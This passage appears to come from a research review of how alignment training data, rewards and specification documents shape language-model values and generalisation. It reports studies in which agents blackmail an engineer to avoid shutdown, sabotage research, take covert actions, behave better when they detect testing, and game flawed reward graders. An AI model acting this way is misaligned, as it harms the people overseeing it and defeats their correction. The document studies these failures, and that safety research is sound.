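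| Share flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point. Flipping the same share by length lowered it by nearly twelve, close to the level of guessing. DPO's score rose slightly when 20% were flipped by length, so random variation probably affects the individual figures, but length-dependent flips did more damage than random ones at every rate and with both methods. With 40% flipped by length, Dr. DPO did worse than guessing. It discounts labels that are inconsistent with the rest, which gives little protection when the wrong labels are consistent with one another.

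When labels are flipped according to a rule, the overall flip rate predicts little because the rule concentrates the errors in certain pairs. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If all the errors fall within one fifth of the pairs, half the labels in that fifth are wrong and the signal there disappears. If they all fall within one tenth, every label in that tenth is wrong, and the model can learn the reversed standard just as it would have learned the right one.

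Mistakes in applying a specification are likely to be systematic too. A labelling model that classes a flattering job reference as ordinary courtesy will do so every time, so its errors will all be on job references and in the same direction. A developer who knows that training tolerates 30% random flips still knows very little about how such a labeller would affect the model.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

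In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the label. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in these rewards. If a grader accepts a share f of the wrong responses and rejects a share g of the right ones, the signal shrinks to

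J = 1 − f − g

of its full size. When both shares equal e, this is the same 1 − 2e as for flipped preference labels.

One study in the survey reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

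Errors that a model can exploit are far more damaging. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. In another, a judge tended to approve responses that began with what looked like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The comparison between random and length-dependent flips is consistent with this.

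### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, a model should learn nothing useful. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured its gains on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
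| An answer matching a label chosen because it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss gave Qwen models nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the random and wrong rewards. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

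Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often worked through a problem by writing Python code, although it couldn't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this increase explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score to 60.9%, but the score was about 71% after training with rewards decided by coin toss. The model must therefore also have become more accurate with code, without it, or both.

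Researchers disagree about how random rewards can favour one style over another. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change a response's probability. They argue that this limit is lopsided and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) agrees that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but finds that this alone does not improve accuracy. It proposes that random rewards do less harm to strong models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

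Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped the Qwen base model on MATH-500 but did not help Llama. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama. They also report that only correct rewards brought stable gains on a fresh set of problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on LiveMathBench, which showed no such signs of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and the paper suggests that it had merely adapted to the expected format.

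Memorised tests can't explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They proved that independent random rewards contain no information about which of a model's responses are correct, so any improvement must come from the model's existing abilities, the prompts and the training method. They applied the same training to successive versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining and midtraining.

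| Version of OLMo 2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

Shortly after midtraining began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain. The effect was erratic in later versions of the model. Across 12 versions from midtraining, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

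Mao and colleagues found that the gain from random rewards depended on how far the model had already been trained. They trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early midtraining on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses written by the midtraining version, the pretraining version gained 2.9 points on average and the midtraining version gained 13.7. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so a developer without them could not count on a result like 68.5%.

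These experiments strongly support the claim that post-training can bring out abilities a model already has. They do not show that correct rewards are unnecessary, since at the end of pretraining correct rewards raised OLMo 2's accuracy by 75 points more than random ones did. For the landlord letter, random rewards could at most strengthen a response the model already tended to give, whether a refusal or a convincing forgery, so they could not transmit the clause.

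### A shuffle test for values

Accuracy, overall win rates and mathematics scores can't show whether labels change a model's values, because none of them measures what the model does when two standards conflict. A decisive test would start with a priority the base model doesn't already follow, such as putting honesty towards strangers ahead of honesty towards the user. If the priority were familiar, the model could recognise what the examples were about and follow it with little help from the labels.

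One model would write both responses in every pair. The two would match in length, tone and willingness to help, and differ only in which standard prevailed. Researchers would then train four copies of the same base model:

- on 10,000 pairs with correct labels
- on the same pairs with every label reversed
- on the same pairs with random labels
- on the same pairs with 30% of the labels flipped

They would test all four copies on conflicts in settings that don't appear in the training data, and compare the last copy with a fifth trained on 1,600 clean pairs.

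If alignment data teaches only format, all the copies should make much the same choices, because the responses in each pair have the same format. If the labels transmit the priority, the copies trained on correct and reversed labels should move in opposite directions, and the copy trained on random labels should stay near its starting point. The copy with 30% of its labels flipped should behave roughly like the one trained on 1,600 clean pairs. A large difference between those two would suggest that the training method handles wrong labels unusually well or badly.

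Even if the copies clearly differ, the cause could be a change of character instead of a change in one standard, so the researchers would also have to measure traits that the pairs did not cover, such as political opinions or willingness to take risks. Testing higher flip rates would also help. Under the simplest version of mode selection, each wrong label cancels a correct one, so 10,000 labels with 45% flipped still leave a surplus of 1,000 in favour of the intended character. The model's choices should then stay the same until almost half the labels are wrong, and switch abruptly once more than half are.

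Bhatia and colleagues reversed the preference labels for political stances, and DPO moved their models towards whichever side the labels favoured. The prompts and responses were the same in both versions, so the labels must account for the difference. This is good evidence that preference labels can carry content. But a stance on immigration is not a choice between two standards, which is what Liu and colleagues' 11,188 scenarios measure. Reversing the labels on matched pairs about conflicting values, then evaluating the trained models on scenarios like theirs, would supply most of what the test needs.

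## Whether reasons and principles carry further than shown behaviour

A preference label records which response was preferred but not why, and many demonstrations also show behaviour with little explanation. A specification usually gives reasons as well, which developers can include in the training data, either in the assistant's responses or in documents about the specification. Reasons might help a model in situations the data doesn't cover, because they can rule out unintended policies that fit the labels and demonstrations as well as the intended one does.

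The arithmetic of mode selection shows how this could work. An honest professional (A) and a character who objects only to illegality (C) both refuse to write the tenant's false salary letter, so bare refusals leave the odds between them unchanged. If a response to prompt x contains a decision y and a reason r, its likelihood ratio is

[P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, C)] × [P(r | x, y, A) / P(r | x, y, C)]

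The first factor is 1, but if A is ten times as likely as C to explain that the landlord would be relying on a false statement, the second factor is 10. Three such refusals then multiply the odds in A's favour by 1,000. This assumes the model treats the reason as evidence about who is speaking. It could instead learn to repeat the reason as a stock phrase while its decisions still follow some other rule.

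### Resisting temptation, with and without an explanation

Kutasov and colleagues studied what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. In one test, the agent learns from emails that the man in charge of shutting it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Two other tests tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

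The obvious remedy was to train on situations like those in the tests. Claude generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse, and the researchers think this was probably because that model was bad at evaluating such cases.

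They then generated new responses under instructions that told the assistant, for example, to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every transcript but now reasoned more about its values. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

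The experiment does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of everything else the instructions changed. In one printed transcript without the instructions, the assistant already gives a reason, rejecting sabotage because it would compromise its integrity. In one with the instructions, the assistant lists its obligations and also decides to object openly to the unfair criteria for judging its work, so it reasons more than the first assistant and also behaves better in other ways.

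In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, explains why the people responsible should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Reaching that rate with well-reasoned transcripts resembling the tests had taken 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

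The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. When they skipped the revision of the users' messages instead, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. The model that wrote the original responses had already been told to follow the constitution, so careful-sounding advice about dilemmas was not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the judgments or both.

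Other results suggest that a model can generalise widely without explanations written for it to imitate. Training on insecure code with no stated motive made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found that good behaviour can spread in a similar way. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and caution, and graded its responses against written criteria. On 44 of 53 other tests, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and it did significantly worse on three. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

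These criteria did reward some explanation, such as stating plainly what risk remained. But the model had no ready-made reasoning to copy, so it is doubtful that the demonstrations in Anthropic's first experiment failed simply because they lacked reasons. Those demonstrations were also narrow, and Kutasov and colleagues found that even seemingly irrelevant variety helped. Scores on the three tests improved faster when harmlessness training included descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts.

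### Reversion to pretraining behaviour

Most of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that this training didn't cover agentic scenarios, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story might.

To test this, they changed the AI's name in the research sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though its rate as Claude was still quite high. Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than AI characters in general, as mode selection would predict. A simpler explanation is that the word "Claude" had become a cue for careful behaviour, and changing the name can't distinguish between the two explanations.

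In a second test, the researchers changed the expectations themselves by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution, then on general chat data. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. Misalignment also fell during reinforcement learning, even in models trained without special documents, which makes it less likely that the rewards had taught the bad behaviour.

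If this account is right, a model trained to refuse the landlord letter in chats might still submit a false salary figure when it fills in rental applications as an AI agent. It would recognize the figure as deceptive, but its safety training would have little influence on its actions.

### Where the reason comes in a refusal

Kim and Kim separated the reason from the decision more cleanly for chat refusals. They edited 256 of their safety demonstrations into versions with a refusal phrase, a reason or both, and trained base models on each version. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless requests sound dangerous, such as a question about blowing up a balloon, and the last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

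| Safety responses used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 40% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 46% | 2–3% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 45% | 2–4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal phrase | 56% | 2–4% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2–6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 63% | 2–3% |
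| Reason only, naming the requested action | 75% | 4–5% |

Adding a reason after a fixed refusal phrase did not help. Much of the damage seems to come from repeating the same opening, since a friendly opening that refused nothing did almost as much harm as a refusal. In another test, Kim and Kim added a refusal phrase only to responses to requests containing the word "shoot", which made up about a fifth of the safety data. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed.

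A model writes from left to right, so the order of reason and refusal determines which can influence the other. When the refusal y comes first, the probability of the whole response is

P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

and the model has to decide before it has written any reason. When the reason comes first, the probability is

P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

and the decision can depend on the reason. A model that begins by describing the danger of blowing up a house has a chance to notice that the user asked about a balloon.

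In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 base models to reflect on a sensitive request before giving a standard refusal. After training on reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 64% after training on the refusals alone. It still answered almost no harmful ones. Reflections that the base models wrote themselves helped less. Standard refusals in the training data evidently cause fewer refusals of harmless questions when a good explanation comes before them.

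The content of a reason also matters. Llama answered 75% of harmless requests after training on reasons such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 63% when the reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior". Models trained on the specific reasons also answered slightly more of the harmful requests. These experiments show that reasons can help a model tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, but none of the requests involved a conflict between two standards the model accepts.

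### Reasoning over the specification's text

The reasons in these datasets explain single cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules themselves, so that it can work out its own reasons for each new case. Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has a model write out its reasoning, citing the policy, before answering. A grader with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, including their reasoning. The same grader then scores new responses in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

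According to OpenAI, older methods such as Constitutional AI use the specification only to produce labels, so "knowledge of the specifications themselves is thereby lost to the model". OpenAI's newer method removes the policy from the prompt but trains the model to write reasoning that uses it. In one example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 decodes the message, cites the policy on helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick and refuses.

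o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it refused fewer harmless requests. It was also a model trained to reason at length, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, later used the method with a specification that forbids covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and explains what to do when that ban conflicts with other goals. They trained models in a narrow set of environments and tested them on 26 evaluations designed to go beyond those environments. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

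Some of that drop may have occurred because the models behaved better when they knew they were being observed. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* reports that the models often recognised they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this recognition lowered the rate of covert actions. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which uses strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones in this way, traces unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is correct, even a model that has learned to reason about a policy can revert to behaviour from pretraining.

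### Documents about the specification

Documents let a developer explain a specification without showing an assistant at work. In their largest experiments of this kind, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on general chat data. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than in the earlier experiments because these models had received little other safety training. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the documents grew to 350 million tokens in total.

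In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared documents with demonstrations that include reasoning. Their specification explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. They tested two Qwen models on scenarios where an email agent discovers its company may replace it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misaligned | Qwen3-32B misaligned |
|---|---|---|
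| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone and demonstrations alone both did much worse than the combination. But on Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning matched the combination when there were enough of them (the tests used up to 80,000), so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. The comparison also covers only the first stage of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning.

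OpenAI's test of training on documents was much less encouraging. It built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour and found that text about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents from Tice and Radmard's group about AIs that choose well, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this step. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

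On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. In chat tests further from the documents, these two copies usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test. All three had similar average scores when acting as agents.

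A larger experiment used documents about Anthropic's constitution to midtrain a 120-billion-parameter base model. The midtrained versions blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, and this difference remained after both supervised fine-tuning and further training on school mathematics. They also kept an advantage on unfamiliar safety questions. But their advantage disappeared after supervised fine-tuning in tests where a user applied pressure over two turns or where two values conflicted.

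Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a version of Gemini with certain good traits, then on demonstrations of those traits. The demonstrations improved the model's results on all four safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the demonstrations. The work took many weeks because midtraining repeatedly damaged the model's general abilities.

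### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Subject of the documents | Later training | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and admirable AIs | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and a broad safety assessment |
| Li and colleagues | A specification on self-preservation | Demonstrations that follow it | Agentic misalignment |
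| 120-billion-parameter model | Claude's constitution | Supervised fine-tuning, then mathematics | Blackmail and safety questions |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits | Demonstrations of the traits | Most of four safety tests |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs facing a choice | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Questions close to the documents, and some chat tests |

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Blackmail fell in every experiment that reported it separately, including OpenAI's. Fiction often features AIs that threaten people to avoid being shut down, so new stories and essays about AI should do most to change a model's expectations about this behaviour. The tests that showed no lasting benefit, such as whether a model stands firm when a user pushes back, probably depend less on what the model expects AIs to be like.

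The documents also differed. OpenAI's documents described individual choices by fictional AIs and the reasons for them, but did not connect those choices to a general account of how the model itself should behave. Li and colleagues' specification dealt directly with the fear of replacement that their test provokes, which gave their documents an advantage.

Differences in later training explain some of the remaining disagreement. The strongest results came from documents followed by demonstrations of the same principles, whereas OpenAI's models were then trained on tasks unrelated to the principles. Baines and colleagues likewise found that descriptions of a rule had less effect without demonstrations of it. But Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when the later training used only general chat data, so matching demonstrations are not always necessary. Kutasov and colleagues warn that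 their methods, developed within Anthropic's training setup, may work differently elsewhere.

The researchers also tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, in a limited set of scenarios. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and they can't fully explain why documents work better than the same content in chat form.

### Whether documents only raise a topic

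OpenAI's researchers suggest that their documents may have worked by making alignment failures more salient, so that the model learned good behaviour more efficiently during later training. If so, documents that discuss deception and sabotage should help about as much whether they show an AI resisting or giving in. The 120-billion-parameter experiment partly fits this explanation, since neither the order of the documents nor the inclusion of explicit reasoning made much lasting difference. But all of its documents supported the same constitution, so it could not test the effect of opposite content.

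A document about bad behaviour can also convey a good standard, just as a newspaper report of a fraud usually makes clear that fraud is wrong. OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AIs presented the behaviour as misalignment, so a model could have learned much the same lesson from them as from documents about well-behaved AIs. Similar scores after training on the two kinds of document are therefore weak evidence that the documents' content had no effect.

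Other results are hard to explain by topic alone. The two kinds of document had opposite effects on questions close to the training material. Li and colleagues gave two models the same ambiguous demonstrations but documents with different reasons for them, and each model's later choices followed the reasons in its own documents. Anthropic's rewriting test, which used advice instead of documents, also suggests that more than topic matters. The original and rewritten responses covered the same dilemmas, but only the rewritten ones greatly reduced misalignment.

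Salience probably explains much of OpenAI's chat results. It could also be enough to teach a familiar standard, since a model that already understands honesty may only need to notice that honesty is relevant. It can't teach a rule the model would not have guessed. To test whether salience or content explains the effect of the landlord clause, a developer could write one set of documents that defends the clause and another, matched in length and subject, that puts loyalty to the user first. If only salience matters, both sets should make the model more careful about deceiving landlords. If the model learns the content, the first set should make it more careful and the second less careful.

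Such a test would also have to check whether the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI points out that documents about AI safety might make models better at detecting safety tests instead of improving their behaviour.

### Stating a principle and following it

Training on documents can teach a model to describe a trait before it teaches the model to show it. Google DeepMind asked its models open questions, such as which principles a language model should follow, and scored the answers against the list of intended traits. Training on documents raised these scores much more than training on demonstrations did. But the first midtrained models that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, models kept endorsing their charter while making choices that went against it.

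Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. The models were trained on different amounts of text, though, so more training may have improved all three without better recall causing the other two improvements. Later reinforcement learning improved recall but not the open-ended answers.

Claude models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference remained after training on high-quality responses in line with the constitution, and was present even in the finished product Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. A model could therefore explain accurately why Claude would refuse to write the landlord letter and still write it.

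Demonstrations have the opposite weakness of teaching habits that go beyond the principle. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote sensible examples of it doing so. After training, the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples included only unclear requests, so they fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The team suspects that documents can cause the same problem, and had more success with a description of the traits that also explained when not to follow them and how to weigh them against each other.

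### Which principles get through

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and a third added detailed subrules instead and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but reasons did more than subrules to prevent models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Qwen3-32B did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time, respectively.

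In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 58 principles from an older Anthropic constitution to choose between pairs of responses, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the choices. For each principle, another model then judged whether the trained model's responses followed that principle better than the original model's did.

The trained model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on being cautious about medical advice, but only 26% on being friendly and 25% on putting humanity first. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates describe behaviour to avoid, while eight of the ten with the lowest describe behaviour to aim for. The average win rate across all 58 principles was 45.5%, so the model had become slightly worse by the standards of its own constitution.

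Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. They may be right, but the training prompts came from a dataset about avoiding harm, and a model that learns to refuse more often will seem both less aggressive and less friendly. The same general caution that accounted for many of the value changes in Olmo could produce much of this pattern. The principles the models learned were also not the ones that best matched people's preferences. Principles describing what to aim for were better than prohibitions at predicting which responses people had chosen in existing datasets.

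*Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to follow rules they have stated themselves, gives another reason why vague principles have little specific effect. Llama's rules were vague, and after it was trained to follow them, even a predictor that had not seen the rules could predict its behaviour more accurately (78.5%, up from 73.0%). The paper concludes that a vague rule pushes a model towards generally good behaviour rather than anything particular to the rule. A clause such as "care about people outside the conversation" might therefore make a model more considerate overall without making it better at telling a false salary letter from a surprise party.

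## What a model does in situations the data never covers

A developer cannot write data for every situation a model will meet, so the model has to generalise from the data it has. It can then pursue a goal the developer did not intend, and ordinary tests miss this because the model remains competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, in simple video games.

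### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco's team trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, moving right had earned the reward as reliably as moving towards the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

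To distinguish this from incompetence, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path through a level, τ. The first averages over possible goals R, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

The second, p_device(τ), averages in the same way over policies that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second. An agent that gets stuck against a wall also earns little reward, but its path is only weak evidence of any goal.

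The training levels varied widely in layout, but that did not help, because the coin's position never changed. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Other false goals were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, then gradually widened the area where it could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

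A raw score can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level collected 59% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.5%, because an agent moving right will run into many coins by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

### Charter or profit

Baines and colleagues built the same kind of ambiguity into their ship-dispatch task. The model sees the details of a trading run and several crews' quotes, and assigns one crew. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run needs. Four tie-breakers then apply in a fixed order: fewest runs this year, most days since the last run, most deferrals this quarter and lowest registry rank. Cost does not appear in the charter.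 The rival motive is to maximise profit, which means choosing the lowest quote because the payment for the run is fixed.

In one training example, Kest was the only crew skilled enough for the run, and its quote of 405 coins was also the lowest (the next lowest was 510). The demonstration was a single line that assigned the run to Kest without giving a reason.

The researchers first trained base models on up to a billion tokens of invented documents, such as memos, logbooks and blog posts, about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained other copies on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, or on unrelated text. All the models then received ordinary instruction training and 8,192 dispatch demonstrations. In the main version, the charter and profit favoured the same crew in every demonstration. The tests used new cases where the two favoured different crews.

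The table shows how often the models followed the charter. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with cases where the two motives diverged. The GLM and larger Gemma models received 190 million tokens of midtraining, and the smaller Gemma model received 50 million.

| Model | Midtraining documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favour the charter | 164 favour profit |
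|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% | 91% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated | 43% | 85% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% | 88% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Unrelated | 22% | 65% | 8% |

When the demonstrations were all ambiguous, GLM followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on documents about it, and chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time after midtraining on documents about profit. Documents can therefore determine what a model does when demonstrations are ambiguous. But 164 demonstrations favouring profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%, and increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%.

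The 2% had so much influence because the two modes agree on the other 8,028 demonstrations, which therefore gave no evidence either way. GLM's choices went from about 13 to 1 in favour of the charter to about 6 to 1 against it, roughly an 80-fold change in the odds. By the odds formula for mode selection, if the 164 demonstrations multiplied the odds equally, each changed them by less than 3%. Under an exact application of Bayes' rule, a profit-seeking choice that breaks the charter should count for far more than that, so training was much less responsive than ideal inference would be.

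The same sensitivity can help a developer. For the smaller Gemma model, 164 demonstrations favouring the charter raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, the same increase as from 50 million tokens of documents. For the larger Gemma model, the demonstrations raised charter-following more than 190 million tokens of documents did. As in CoinRun, varying a small share of the training cases made a large difference because those cases distinguished the intended goal from its rival.

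Baines and colleagues conclude that 2% of conflicting data reverses a model's preference in either direction. This slightly overstates the result for GLM, because the version trained on profit documents still chose profit more often than the charter (46% to 38%) after 164 demonstrations of the charter.

### What the models said and what they chose

The two charter-trained GLM models, one trained with the 164 contrary demonstrations and one without, gave nearly identical answers in conversation. They did about equally well on a quiz about the seven clauses. They were also about equally likely to list the criteria when asked how they would pick a crew, and to state a preference for following rules over making money. A developer who only questioned the models would have had no warning that one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

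The researchers also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. With only ambiguous demonstrations, GLM followed the charter at a steady rate as the extra cost rose. After the 164 contrary demonstrations, that rate fell sharply with the extra cost. So the model now gave the charter too little weight against cost, rather than having simply forgotten it.

Baines and colleagues found more resistance to conflicting demonstrations when they repeated the *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments on self-preservation in a more realistic setting. They replaced some of the demonstrations with responses that broke the specification. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% when these responses made up 2% of the demonstrations, and to 67%, the same as before any of this training, when they made up 20%. Without training on the documents, the rate was already 65% at 2%. Qwen3-32B returned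 to its original rate only when 80% of the demonstrations broke the specification. One cause of the difference may be that the demonstrations here included written reasoning, whereas the dispatch demonstrations gave no reasons.

### Clauses that nobody demonstrated

In a separate test, Baines and colleagues gave models only demonstrations where the charter and profit diverged and the choice followed the charter. Five of the seven clauses decided at least some of these cases. The weekly limit and the tie-breaker on deferrals decided none, although the midtraining documents explained both.

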